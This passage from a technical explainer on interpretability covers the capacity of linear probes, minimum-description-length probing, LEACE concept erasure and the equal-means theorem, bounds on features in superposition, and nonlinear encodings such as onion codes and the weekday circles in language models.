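3. Use it to send the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are through.

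With two equally common labels, each label takes 1 bit to send at first. If the first probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the next labels take 0.15 bits each. If a probe needs half the data before it predicts well, the labels in that half take nearly 1 bit each. A second method, the "variational code", sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for those that need high precision.

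Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment using a large MLP with two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before any context enters. Sending the tags without a probe would take more than 5,000 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
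| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags takes nearly twice as many bits. The variational code gives similar results, and its training also removes units the probe does not need. At that layer it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for real tags, and to 214 and 137 for random ones. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and code length in none.

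Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. With random weights above the word vectors, accuracy on part of speech at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Measuring code length addresses much of the capacity argument without requiring a linear probe. The result still depends on the choice of probe and training procedure, because a different learner might need fewer examples.

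### When a linear probe is not weak

The capacity argument assumes that linear classifiers can do little, which is true only when there are enough examples for the number of coordinates. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. In the form given by *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), for N points in M dimensions and a classifier without a constant term, the number is

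C(N, M) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose M−1)]

The points must be in "general position", meaning that no M or fewer of them are linearly dependent. A constant term counts as one extra dimension, so for the four corners of a square, a classifier with a constant has M = 3. It can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels.

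*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that when N is no larger than M, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2^(N−1), so the classifier can reproduce all 2^N labellings. For example, with 300 labelled sentences (N) and hidden representations of 4,096 coordinates (M), a linear probe can perfectly fit every one of the 2³⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Ordinary algebra shows how. Let H be the matrix whose 300 rows are the hidden vectors and y a list of 300 labels, each +1 or −1, chosen in any way at all. If the rows are linearly independent, the weights

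w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

satisfy Hw = y exactly, so every sentence gets a score equal to its label. Adding to w any vector perpendicular to all 300 rows changes none of these scores, and such vectors fill a space of 3,796 dimensions. The training data therefore leave most of the probe's direction undetermined. A perfect fit to the 300 sentences says nothing about whether the model encodes the concept.

As the amount of data grows, a linear classifier gradually loses its freedom to fit arbitrary labels. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the threshold at twice as many data points as dimensions. With 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit exactly half of all possible labellings, and with many more points it can fit almost none.

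Real hidden vectors may also lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. The theorem then applies with the dimension of that subspace, according to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020). If the 300 vectors occupied only 100 dimensions, a linear classifier could fit fewer than one labelling in 100 million.

Testing on new examples is the basic safeguard. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained a linear probe with 1,024 weights on shuffled labels and found an accuracy of 48.75% on examples outside the training set, about what guessing would give. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) ran the same test on probes that predict whether a model's medical answer is correct. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 with real ones. But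 one of the shuffled probes reached 0.622 at its best layer, so a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best result should select the control's best layer in the same way. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and everything else in the input, so it cannot show that a probe detects correctness rather than something correlated with it.

Nonlinear probes can fail this test in large numbers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 MLP probes fitted their training data well, but only 165 of those also did well on new data. The other 426 had memorised their training examples.

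A linear probe's failure on new data is also hard to interpret when the probe was trained on few examples. One probe in *Before the Choice* (2026) had 5,376 coordinates but only 2,625 training cases. In a follow-up experiment in the same paper, the score on a control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as training cases increased from about 218 to 852, so someone who had stopped at 218 might have concluded that the information was missing.

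Penalising large weights also limits what a linear probe can learn. Xu and colleagues derive an error bound for linear predictors that depends on the size of the weights and of the vectors, not on the number of coordinates. A linear probe with 4,096 coordinates can therefore be a weak learner or a strong one, depending on how the researcher trains it.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

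Capacity is a matter of degree, so it does not single out any family of probes. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) derive a shortlist of families from a different requirement. They imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but use different coordinates for their hidden vectors. A probe meant to detect what a network represents should work equally well on both, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

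Two networks can give the same output scores even if their hidden vectors differ at the final layer, where a linear readout turns each hidden vector into scores. If one network's hidden vectors are h, another can use h′ = Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix, and adjust its readout to give the same scores. This change of coordinates is called affine. It is provably the only possible difference between networks with final layers of the same width, under mild assumptions (for example, that the hidden vectors span the whole space).

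A linear probe passes the test. The toy probe for plural nouns computed the score 2h₁ − h₂ − 1, which is 1.5 for "dogs" at (1.5, 0.5). Suppose a second network stores the sum and the difference of the two coordinates instead, so that "dogs" is at (2, 1). The probe 0.5h′₁ + 1.5h′₂ − 1 is also linear and gives every word the same score as the old probe, including 1.5 for "dogs".

A probe limited to a few chosen products of coordinates may stop working when the coordinates change. For example, if the new coordinates are h′₁ = h₁ + h₂ and h′₂ = h₁ − h₂, the single product h₁h₂ becomes (h′₁² − h′₂²)/4, which has two terms. In 64 dimensions, Lee and Kondor fitted a probe with 50 such terms, then changed the coordinates and kept the same choice of terms. Its predictions became far worse than always guessing the average. A probe with all the quadratic terms carried over to the new coordinates with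 errors of about one part in 100 billion.

Lee and Kondor's main theorem also requires a family of probes to be shallow, meaning that its score functions form a finite-dimensional linear space. Apart from the trivial family whose score is always zero, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet all the requirements. Constants are degree 0, linear probes are degree 1, and probes that can also multiply pairs of coordinates are degree 2. Lee and Kondor also accept a version that needs less computation, which uses a small number of products of weighted sums and adds all the terms of lower degree. This version stays within its family under any affine change.

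Only the shallowness requirement excludes MLPs. An MLP begins with weighted sums, which can absorb any affine change of coordinates, so an MLP of a given size passes the stability test too. The theorem therefore supports preferring linear probes to MLPs only if one already accepts the capacity argument in this form.

It also does not favour degree 1 over degree 2. That choice again depends on capacity. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and a full quadratic probe has 8,394,753. By Cover's count, the quadratic probe could fit any labelling of 8,394,753 points in general position, which is far more points than most probing studies have.

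The result is exact only at the final layer, but researchers often probe middle layers, where Lee and Kondor expect different or only approximate symmetries. These might allow richer families of probes. The theorem also concerns only which probes are available, and training on two equivalent networks may not choose equivalent probes. The usual penalty on large weights depends on the coordinates, because stretching an axis lets a smaller weight have the same effect. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore yield linear probes that disagree, especially when examples are few and the penalty strongly influences which probe is chosen.

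## Exactly which concepts can a linear classifier detect?

If the average hidden vector differs between a concept's labels, some linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. If the averages are equal, no linear classifier does, at least when a convex loss measures the predictions. An invertible affine change of coordinates preserves whether the averages are equal, so whether any linear classifier can detect the concept is the same for two equivalent networks, even though linear probes trained on them can disagree.

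### The equal-means theorem

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call a concept guarded against a class V of predictors when the V-information about it is smaller than some chosen ε. *LEACE* uses a stricter definition. A concept is linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one picks. The paper proves that for hidden vectors h and class labels z, the following conditions are equivalent:

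- The concept is linearly guarded.
- Every class has the same mean vector, E[h | z = i] = E[h].
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every label.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class.

For a two-valued concept, the link between means and covariance is a single line of algebra. If a fraction p of the inputs has label 1 and the rest have label 0, and the class means are μ₁ and μ₀, then

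Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The covariance vector is a positive multiple of the difference of the means, so one is zero exactly when the other is. For a concept with continuous values, such as age, zero covariance still means that no linear predictor does better than a constant, but only under squared-error loss.

The proof that equal means defeat every linear predictor uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. For example, the squares of 1 and 3 average to 5, while the square of their average is 4. The argument runs as follows:

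1. Take any linear score, w·h + b, and any convex loss. Within one class the label is fixed, so the loss is a convex function of the score.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss in that class is at least the loss at the class's average score.
3. Because the score is linear, the class's average score is the score of its mean vector, w·μ + b.
4. All classes have the same mean vector, so this is the same number for each of them, and a constant guess could output it.
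5. The predictor's total loss is therefore at least that of a constant guess.

Linearity enters at step 3. A nonlinear probe could compute h², whose average can differ between two classes with the same mean.

For the other direction, one convex loss is enough. Suppose that a constant guess is the best linear predictor under the logistic loss. The best constant gives every input the probability p. Starting from this guess, with all weights at zero, a small change in the weights might lower the loss. For a single example, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is (predicted probability − z)h. Averaged over all examples, it is

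E[(p − z)h] = pE[h] − pμ₁ = p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

The slope must be zero at a minimum of the loss, and since p is neither 0 nor 1, this requires the means μ₀ and μ₁ to be equal. If they differ, moving the weights slightly along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to each class separately.

This half of the proof fails for some convex losses, including the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. Suppose 90% of examples are positive, and a single coordinate is +1 for half of the positives and 60% of the negatives, and −1 for all others. The class means are 0 and 0.2, so logistic regression can use the coordinate to lower its loss slightly. A support vector machine gains nothing from it, because positives far outnumber negatives at both values, so always guessing "positive" already minimises the hinge loss. Logistic regression is therefore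 a better check that a concept is gone.

### From the theorem to LEACE

The theorem turns erasure into a problem with an exact solution. An affine eraser replaces h with Ph + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector. If c is the covariance between h and the label, the covariance after the edit is Pc, so the eraser works exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this. LEACE is the affine eraser that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors:

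r(h) = h − W⁻¹ΠW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of h, W = Σ^(−1/2) is the "whitening" matrix, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wc. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) The formula has three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract the mean and multiply by W. The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
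2. Project. In whitened coordinates, two weighted sums are uncorrelated exactly when their weights are perpendicular. The component along Wc therefore holds all the covariance with the label, and Π picks it out.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply that component by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract it from h.

For a two-valued concept, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − c × [w·(h − μ)] / (w·c), where w = Σ⁻¹c

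The vector w holds the weights of the least-squares regression of the label on h. LEACE uses w to measure how much to remove, then subtracts that amount along c. When w and c point in different directions, the projection is oblique, meaning that it does not move vectors at right angles to the surface they land on.

The requirement Pc = 0 fixes the direction in which vectors move but not the hyperplane they land on. Mean projection projects onto the hyperplane perpendicular to c, which makes it an orthogonal projection. LEACE projects onto the hyperplane perpendicular to w, which lets the remaining coordinates restore part of what the edit removes.

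In an example from *LEACE*, the representation h has two coordinates. The first coordinate and the label are each +1 or −1, chosen independently at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. This gives four equally likely points, with overall mean (0, 0), c = (0, 1) and w = (−1, 1). The score w·h is the second coordinate minus the first, which equals the label. LEACE subtracts this score from the second coordinate. The table compares the result with mean projection and with one round of INLP that uses least-squares regression as its classifier.

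| Label | Original | LEACE | Mean projection | One INLP round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Mean squared change | | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Whitening takes the first two points to (0.45, 1.34) and (1.34, −0.45). The projection moves both to (0.89, 0.45), and unwhitening takes them to (1, 1). LEACE and mean projection both make the two classes identical, but LEACE changes the vectors half as much because the first coordinate helps to reconstruct the second. INLP changes them least, but one round is not enough, as in the earlier example with correlated features, because the class means are still (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5).

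INLP would have succeeded in one round if the second coordinate had held only the label. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Mixing a concept with an unrelated variable through an invertible change of coordinates raises the number of rounds from one to two, although removing one direction is enough in either case. In another test, a concept occupied two directions in an eight-dimensional space. Iterative erasure stopped after two rounds when the coordinates were only rotated, but always took eight when the axes were also stretched. The number of rounds therefore doesn't measure how many directions a network uses for a concept.

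### Convex loss and accuracy come apart

A linearly guarded concept can still be partly predictable by a linear classifier with a threshold. Suppose a representation has a single coordinate and two equally common classes. Class A is always at 0, and class B is at −1 or +1 equally often. Both classes have mean 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, and using the coordinate as a score gives an AUROC of 0.5. But a classifier that labels everything above 0.5 as B correctly labels all of A and half of B, for an accuracy of 75%.

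The theorem holds because a convex loss depends on how far each score is from the threshold. Three quarters of the examples are on the correct side by 0.5, and one quarter are on the wrong side by 1.5, so the weighted distances cancel exactly. With h − 0.5 as the score, the average logistic loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. Logistic regression therefore sets the weight to zero and misses the threshold that classifies 75% of the examples correctly. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however large, and the corresponding loss is not convex.

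The gap can be almost as large as we like. If class B is at +1 in 99% of cases and at −99 in the remaining 1%, its mean is still 0, but the same threshold is right 99.5% of the time and the coordinate's AUROC is 0.99. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. But a fully trained logistic probe would give every example the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

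Whether a concept is guarded therefore depends on which predictors are allowed. Ravfogel and colleagues also analyse linear classifiers that output only two probabilities, one on each side of the threshold. If these are 75% and 25%, the threshold at 0.5 in the first example has an average logistic loss of 0.56, while the best constant guess from these two values has a loss of 0.84. The concept is guarded against ordinary logistic regression but not against these two-level classifiers.

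The same caution applies to what *LEACE* calls "statistical parity" for every linear classifier. In discussions of fairness, the term usually means that a classifier makes positive decisions equally often for each group. *LEACE* only requires the average raw score to be equal across classes. In the first example, the threshold at 0.5 labels half of class B as B but none of class A. Average probabilities can differ too. The score 2h − 2 averages −2 in both classes, but the logistic function converts it to a probability of 12% for class A and an average of 26% for class B.

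### Equal means overall, unequal means within groups

A concept that is linearly guarded over a whole data set may still be readable within part of it, as with gender among the biographies of nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that erasing a concept can even force it to be readable in this way. Its experiment used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. A pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

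Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax is on average d points higher when the condition is present, with or without a tube. If m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of images without the condition, with and without a tube, then the overall averages are m₁ + 0.88d for images with a tube and m₀ + 0.11d for the others. Linear guardedness makes these equal, so

m₁ − m₀ = −0.77d

Among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77d lower. So a linear score that still helps predict the diagnosis also contains information about the tube, even once the diagnosis is known. The paper proves that this conflict arises whenever the task and the hidden concept are associated.

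After LEACE, a linear classifier that also received the diagnosis still detected the tube slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.564 among images without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The data used to fit the eraser included the test images, so sampling error does not explain these figures. A variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis lowered them to 0.502 and 0.483. It also harmed pneumothorax detection less. In the main experiment, which applied the eraser to new patients, LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, while the variant reduced it only to 0.865.

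The biography experiment in *LEACE* gives similar evidence. A classifier for professions recognised some professions more often in men's biographies and others more often in women's, with a typical gap of 0.198. The gap fell to 0.084 after LEACE removed gender, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158. The theorem gives no guarantee about this gap because it compares decisions within each profession.

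### Why a finite sample leaves a trace

The theorem is about population means, but a researcher can only estimate these from a sample. An eraser makes the class means equal on the data used to fit it, but a small difference remains on new data. Jin and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 1,024 independent coordinates, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. They estimated the difference between the class means from a sample, projected it out, trained a new linear probe on 2,000 other vectors, and tested it on another 2,000.

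| Vectors used to estimate the direction | AUROC of the fresh probe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction, no estimate needed | 0.499 |

The estimated direction is slightly wrong in each of the 1,023 irrelevant coordinates, and these small errors add up. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a rough formula for d coordinates and a sample of n vectors, of which a fraction p have the concept. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the remaining mean difference is about

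(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

This does not depend on how strongly the network encoded the concept, as long as the original difference was large compared with the sampling error. If both classes are normally distributed, a linear score can reach an AUROC of at most about Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 768 coordinates and n = 90,000 vectors, half of them positive (p = 0.5), this limit is 0.55. With 4,096 coordinates, lowering the limit to 0.51 would take about 13 million vectors.

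The paper's results on photos of celebrities' faces are consistent with this estimate. After LEACE, linear classifiers detected the erased attributes in new images with average AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. On the images used to fit the eraser, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 in every case.

That perfect score is not evidence of successful erasure. When the sample means are equal, the slope of the logistic loss at zero weights is zero, so training a probe on the same sample leaves it at a constant guess. Erasure has to be tested on new data, where a result slightly above chance may be only sampling error. If so, fitting the eraser on more data should bring the result closer to chance, as in the simulation.

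### How many features can be read linearly at once

The equal-means theorem sets a low bar, because any improvement on a constant guess counts as detection. Suppose a layer stores m features by adding up fixed vectors:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

If each feature is either 0 or 1 and independent of the others, the two class means for feature i differ by exactly aᵢ. A linear classifier can therefore always detect the feature to some degree, even if the layer has far more features than dimensions. But interference from the other features may make the classifier inaccurate.

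In an extreme case, a single number stores z₁ − z₂, the difference between two features that are each usually zero and otherwise positive. If the features are rarely active together, setting negative values to zero recovers z₁ almost perfectly, but a linear decoder cannot distinguish a low z₁ from a high z₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two features in one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

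Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions accurate linear reading requires. They assume that the layer adds up fixed vectors as above, that feature values lie between −1 and 1, and that at most k of the m features are nonzero for any input. Each feature has its own linear probe, which must come within ε of the correct value for every permitted combination of features. For a fixed ε, the number of dimensions has these bounds, up to constant factors:

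- k² log m dimensions are enough.
- (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions are necessary.
- If the decoder may be nonlinear, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

The factor k² comes from interference between features. If the probe for feature i has weights bᵢ, every other active feature j adds zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) to the probe's score. The score can include up to k such terms, so it is enough to keep each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ below ε/k. Random directions have overlaps this small once the number of dimensions reaches about 4k² ln m/ε².

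With a million features, ten active at a time and ε = 0.5, this construction needs about 22,100 dimensions. A billion features would need only 33,200, but doubling the number of active features would quadruple the number of dimensions needed. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the construction guarantees accurate reading for at most four active features.

The proof of the lower bound shows that no other choice of vectors does much better. The overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ form a matrix whose rank is at most the number of dimensions, but a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else must have a high rank. So if there are too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. Counting these pairs shows that at least 2k features must interfere with the same probe. At least k of them shift its score in the same direction, and together they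 produce an error larger than ε.

These are worst-case bounds. They require accurate reading for every combination of k features, including combinations that no real text would produce. Overlaps with random signs partly cancel on a typical input, so many more features may be readable from a real layer most of the time.

Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound also applies when features are either present or absent and each probe's score only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, as long as k is smaller than √m. Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to the probe does not remove the bound.

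Their results also show that the vector aᵢ that stores a feature can point in a different direction from the weights bᵢ that read it. Accurate reading requires bᵢ to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store other features, but bᵢ does not have to be parallel to aᵢ. The two can even be almost perpendicular if they are long enough. They are certain to be closely aligned only if both have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small. LEACE similarly reads a concept with the weights w but removes it along c. A probe's weights can therefore be a poor guide to the direction in which the network stores the concept.

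## Which encodings does a linear classifier miss, and do trained networks use them?

A linear classifier trained with a convex loss misses a concept completely when the representations have the same mean vector for every label. It can also do poorly when the means differ, if no flat surface comes close to separating the labels. In both cases, a simple nonlinear feature may still predict the concept perfectly, as small two-dimensional examples show.

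### Four geometries in the plane

| Geometry | One label | The other label | Class means | Simplest nonlinear feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | both (0, 0) | h₁h₂ |
| Crossed spreads | cloud along h₂ = h₁ | cloud along h₂ = −h₁ | both (0, 0) | h₁h₂ |
| Shells | circle of radius 1 | circle of radius 2 | both (0, 0) | h₁² + h₂² |
| Weekdays on a circle | Monday, Wednesday, Friday | the other four days | (−0.04, 0.18) and (0.03, −0.14) | a cubic |

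Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose h₁ is 1 when a sentence's subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and h₂ encodes the verb's number the same way, so that every sentence lies at one of the four corners (±1, ±1). The sentence is grammatical when the signs match, so the product h₁h₂ gives the label, but neither coordinate alone gives any information about it. Each label's two corners average to (0, 0) if they are equally common. A line can separate one corner from the other three and classify 75% of the points correctly, but logistic regression does not find that line because the two labels have the same mean.

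The two classes can also form elongated clouds that cross at their centres. Suppose both are normally distributed with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other. Each coordinate on its own then has the same distribution in both classes. The best classifier again uses the sign of h₁h₂. It is right about 80% of the time and makes errors because the clouds overlap near the centre. The best single line is right 62% of the time. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports classes whose spreads had different orientations in an image network after LEACE had equalised the class means.

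When one class surrounds the other, opposite points cancel, so both class means lie at the centre. If the inner class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the outer class on a circle of radius 2, the sign of h₁h₂ doesn't separate them, but the squared length does, since it is 1 for the inner class and 4 for the outer. A line can cut off a third of the outer circle without crossing the inner one, which gives an accuracy of 67%. The earlier example, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 or +1, is the one-dimensional version.

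A linear classifier can read some concepts from a curved arrangement. Suppose a network places the seven weekdays at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The first coordinate, h₁, is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A line can also separate any other single day, or any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend.

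However, a line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on each side of it must be consecutive. It therefore cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. The best line classifies five of the seven days correctly, one more than always answering "no". The concept is not linearly guarded, because the class means differ slightly.

A quadratic probe works on the other three geometries but cannot separate this set either, because a quadratic curve crosses a circle at most four times and the label changes six times around the circle. A cubic probe can separate it. Let x = −0.22h₁ + 0.97h₂, which measures how close a day is to Wednesday. Then 4x³ − 3x is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Monday and Friday, and negative for the other four days.

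Adding dimensions can remove these limits. In six dimensions, a flat surface can split any seven points in general position into any two groups. A network can also make exclusive-or linearly readable by adding a coordinate for the product h₁h₂. Whether linear classifiers miss much in practice therefore depends on which arrangements trained networks use.

### Magnitude as a code

In an early example, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and update a single hidden vector at each step. The training data were a million sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 possible tokens. After a special marker, the network had to repeat the sequence, receiving each token it produced as its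 next input. The hidden vectors had between 48 and 1,024 coordinates, depending on the network. All the networks learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences without error.

Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, or set of directions. If so, copying the subspace for position three from one hidden vector to another should change only the third token of the output. To find such subspaces, they trained a rotation of the hidden vector and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. They also looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often changing the hidden vector produced the intended output.

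| Coordinates in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces for single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspaces for pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled token vectors | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row tests whether the network instead uses the same direction for a token wherever it occurs and marks the position by magnitude. For example, suppose tokens a and b have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first three positions have scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The scaled vectors for the sequence b, a, b then sum to (0.1, 1.01). The second component is the largest, so the first token is b. The network outputs b, receives it back as input and subtracts it, which leaves (0.1, 0.01). The first component is now the largest, so the next token is a, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues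 call these "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

In this toy version, a linear classifier can always tell whether the first token is a or b. It can identify the second token correctly in at most six of the eight possible sequences, and the third in at most five. The class means differ for every position, but the larger layers mask the smaller ones.

To test the explanation in real networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector e for each token and a scale s for each position (in practice a separate scale for each coordinate). They then replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference to the hidden vector:

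h′ = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old)

In the network with 64 coordinates, this method worked 87% of the time, but only 21% of the time when the parameters that control how the scale changes with position were fixed. The method also works on large networks, where linear subspaces exist, so its success alone does not show that a network lacks them. The evidence that the small networks lack them is that the search for subspaces failed there. The search can work on small networks, since it succeeded on equally small ones that did not receive their own outputs as inputs.

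With 64 coordinates, linear and MLP probes both failed to read the whole sequence in one step, while a probe that produced one token at a time and received each as its next input succeeded. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without this feedback cannot read the onion code. The experiment does not show this, because training may have failed to find a good MLP, and a deep enough network could perform all the subtractions in one pass.

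These networks learned the onion code in ordinary training, but on an artificial task and only when they had little room for separate directions. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions would have required 270 distinguishable directions, while the onion code requires 30. The onion code also suits this task unusually well, because the network only needs to retrieve the tokens in order. Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether such codes are useful in networks trained on more complex, real-world tasks.

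In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, released a puzzle that contains a network with a simpler magnitude code. The network passes a 384-dimensional vector from a standard text encoder through a five-layer MLP and gives eight yes-or-no answers, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour, a person or a country. Each answer is right more than 95% of the time. In the 64-dimensional second hidden layer, linear probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the eight features. For "country", a linear probe reaches 0.487 and an MLP probe reaches 0.987.

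The square of the food score predicts "country" by itself with an AUROC of 0.976. A quadratic probe on the eight directions of greatest variation reaches 0.97 and relies mostly on the square of one weighted sum, whose direction is close to that of the linear food probe (cosine 0.87). The length of the hidden vector is less informative, with an AUROC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country only tend to have shorter vectors. Assigning each text to the nearer class mean is right 49.5% of the time, and no "and", "or" or exclusive-or of two other features matches the country label more than 51.2% of the time.

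The network therefore stores two features on one axis. The sign of the score shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. In round numbers, a text about food might lie at +1 if it mentions a country and at +3 if it does not, while other texts lie at −1 or −3. Texts that mention a country and texts that don't then both have mean zero, as in the one-dimensional version of the shells. The four combinations of food and country are about equally common, with 365 to 386 texts each, so a linear probe cannot use one feature to guess the other.

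The puzzle asks solvers to find the feature that is not linear. Its makers chose this network because it has one, so it is not evidence of how common such features are. One solver produced such a feature on purpose by training a similar network with gradient reversal against a linear adversary for "country" in a two-dimensional layer. The linear AUROC fell from about 0.78 to 0.519, but an MLP still reached 0.974. The solver had not specified any shape, but texts that mention a country formed two separate clumps, with the other texts in a band between them. In this arrangement, the two classes can have nearly the same mean and still be easy for the network's later layers to tell apart.

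### Circles that language models compute with

Large language models trained on ordinary text arrange some concepts in curves. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They trained or reused sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and grouped the autoencoders' features by how similar their directions were. They then tested whether each group could be rotated into parts that are independent of each other or never active together. For instance, latitude and longitude are separate quantities even if a network stores them in the same plane. A circle can't be split this way, because knowing one coordinate always restricts the other.

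The groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this test among 1,000 groups from GPT-2. In all three, the points lie around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also has circles for weekdays and months.

To test whether models compute with these circles, Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months.

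| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the task, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden vector at the word for the starting day. They fitted two weighted sums that give the day's position on the circle, changed that position to another day's, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

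They also moved the point to places on and off the circle where no weekday lies, and Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle. The model seems to represent time continuously around the circle. It places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

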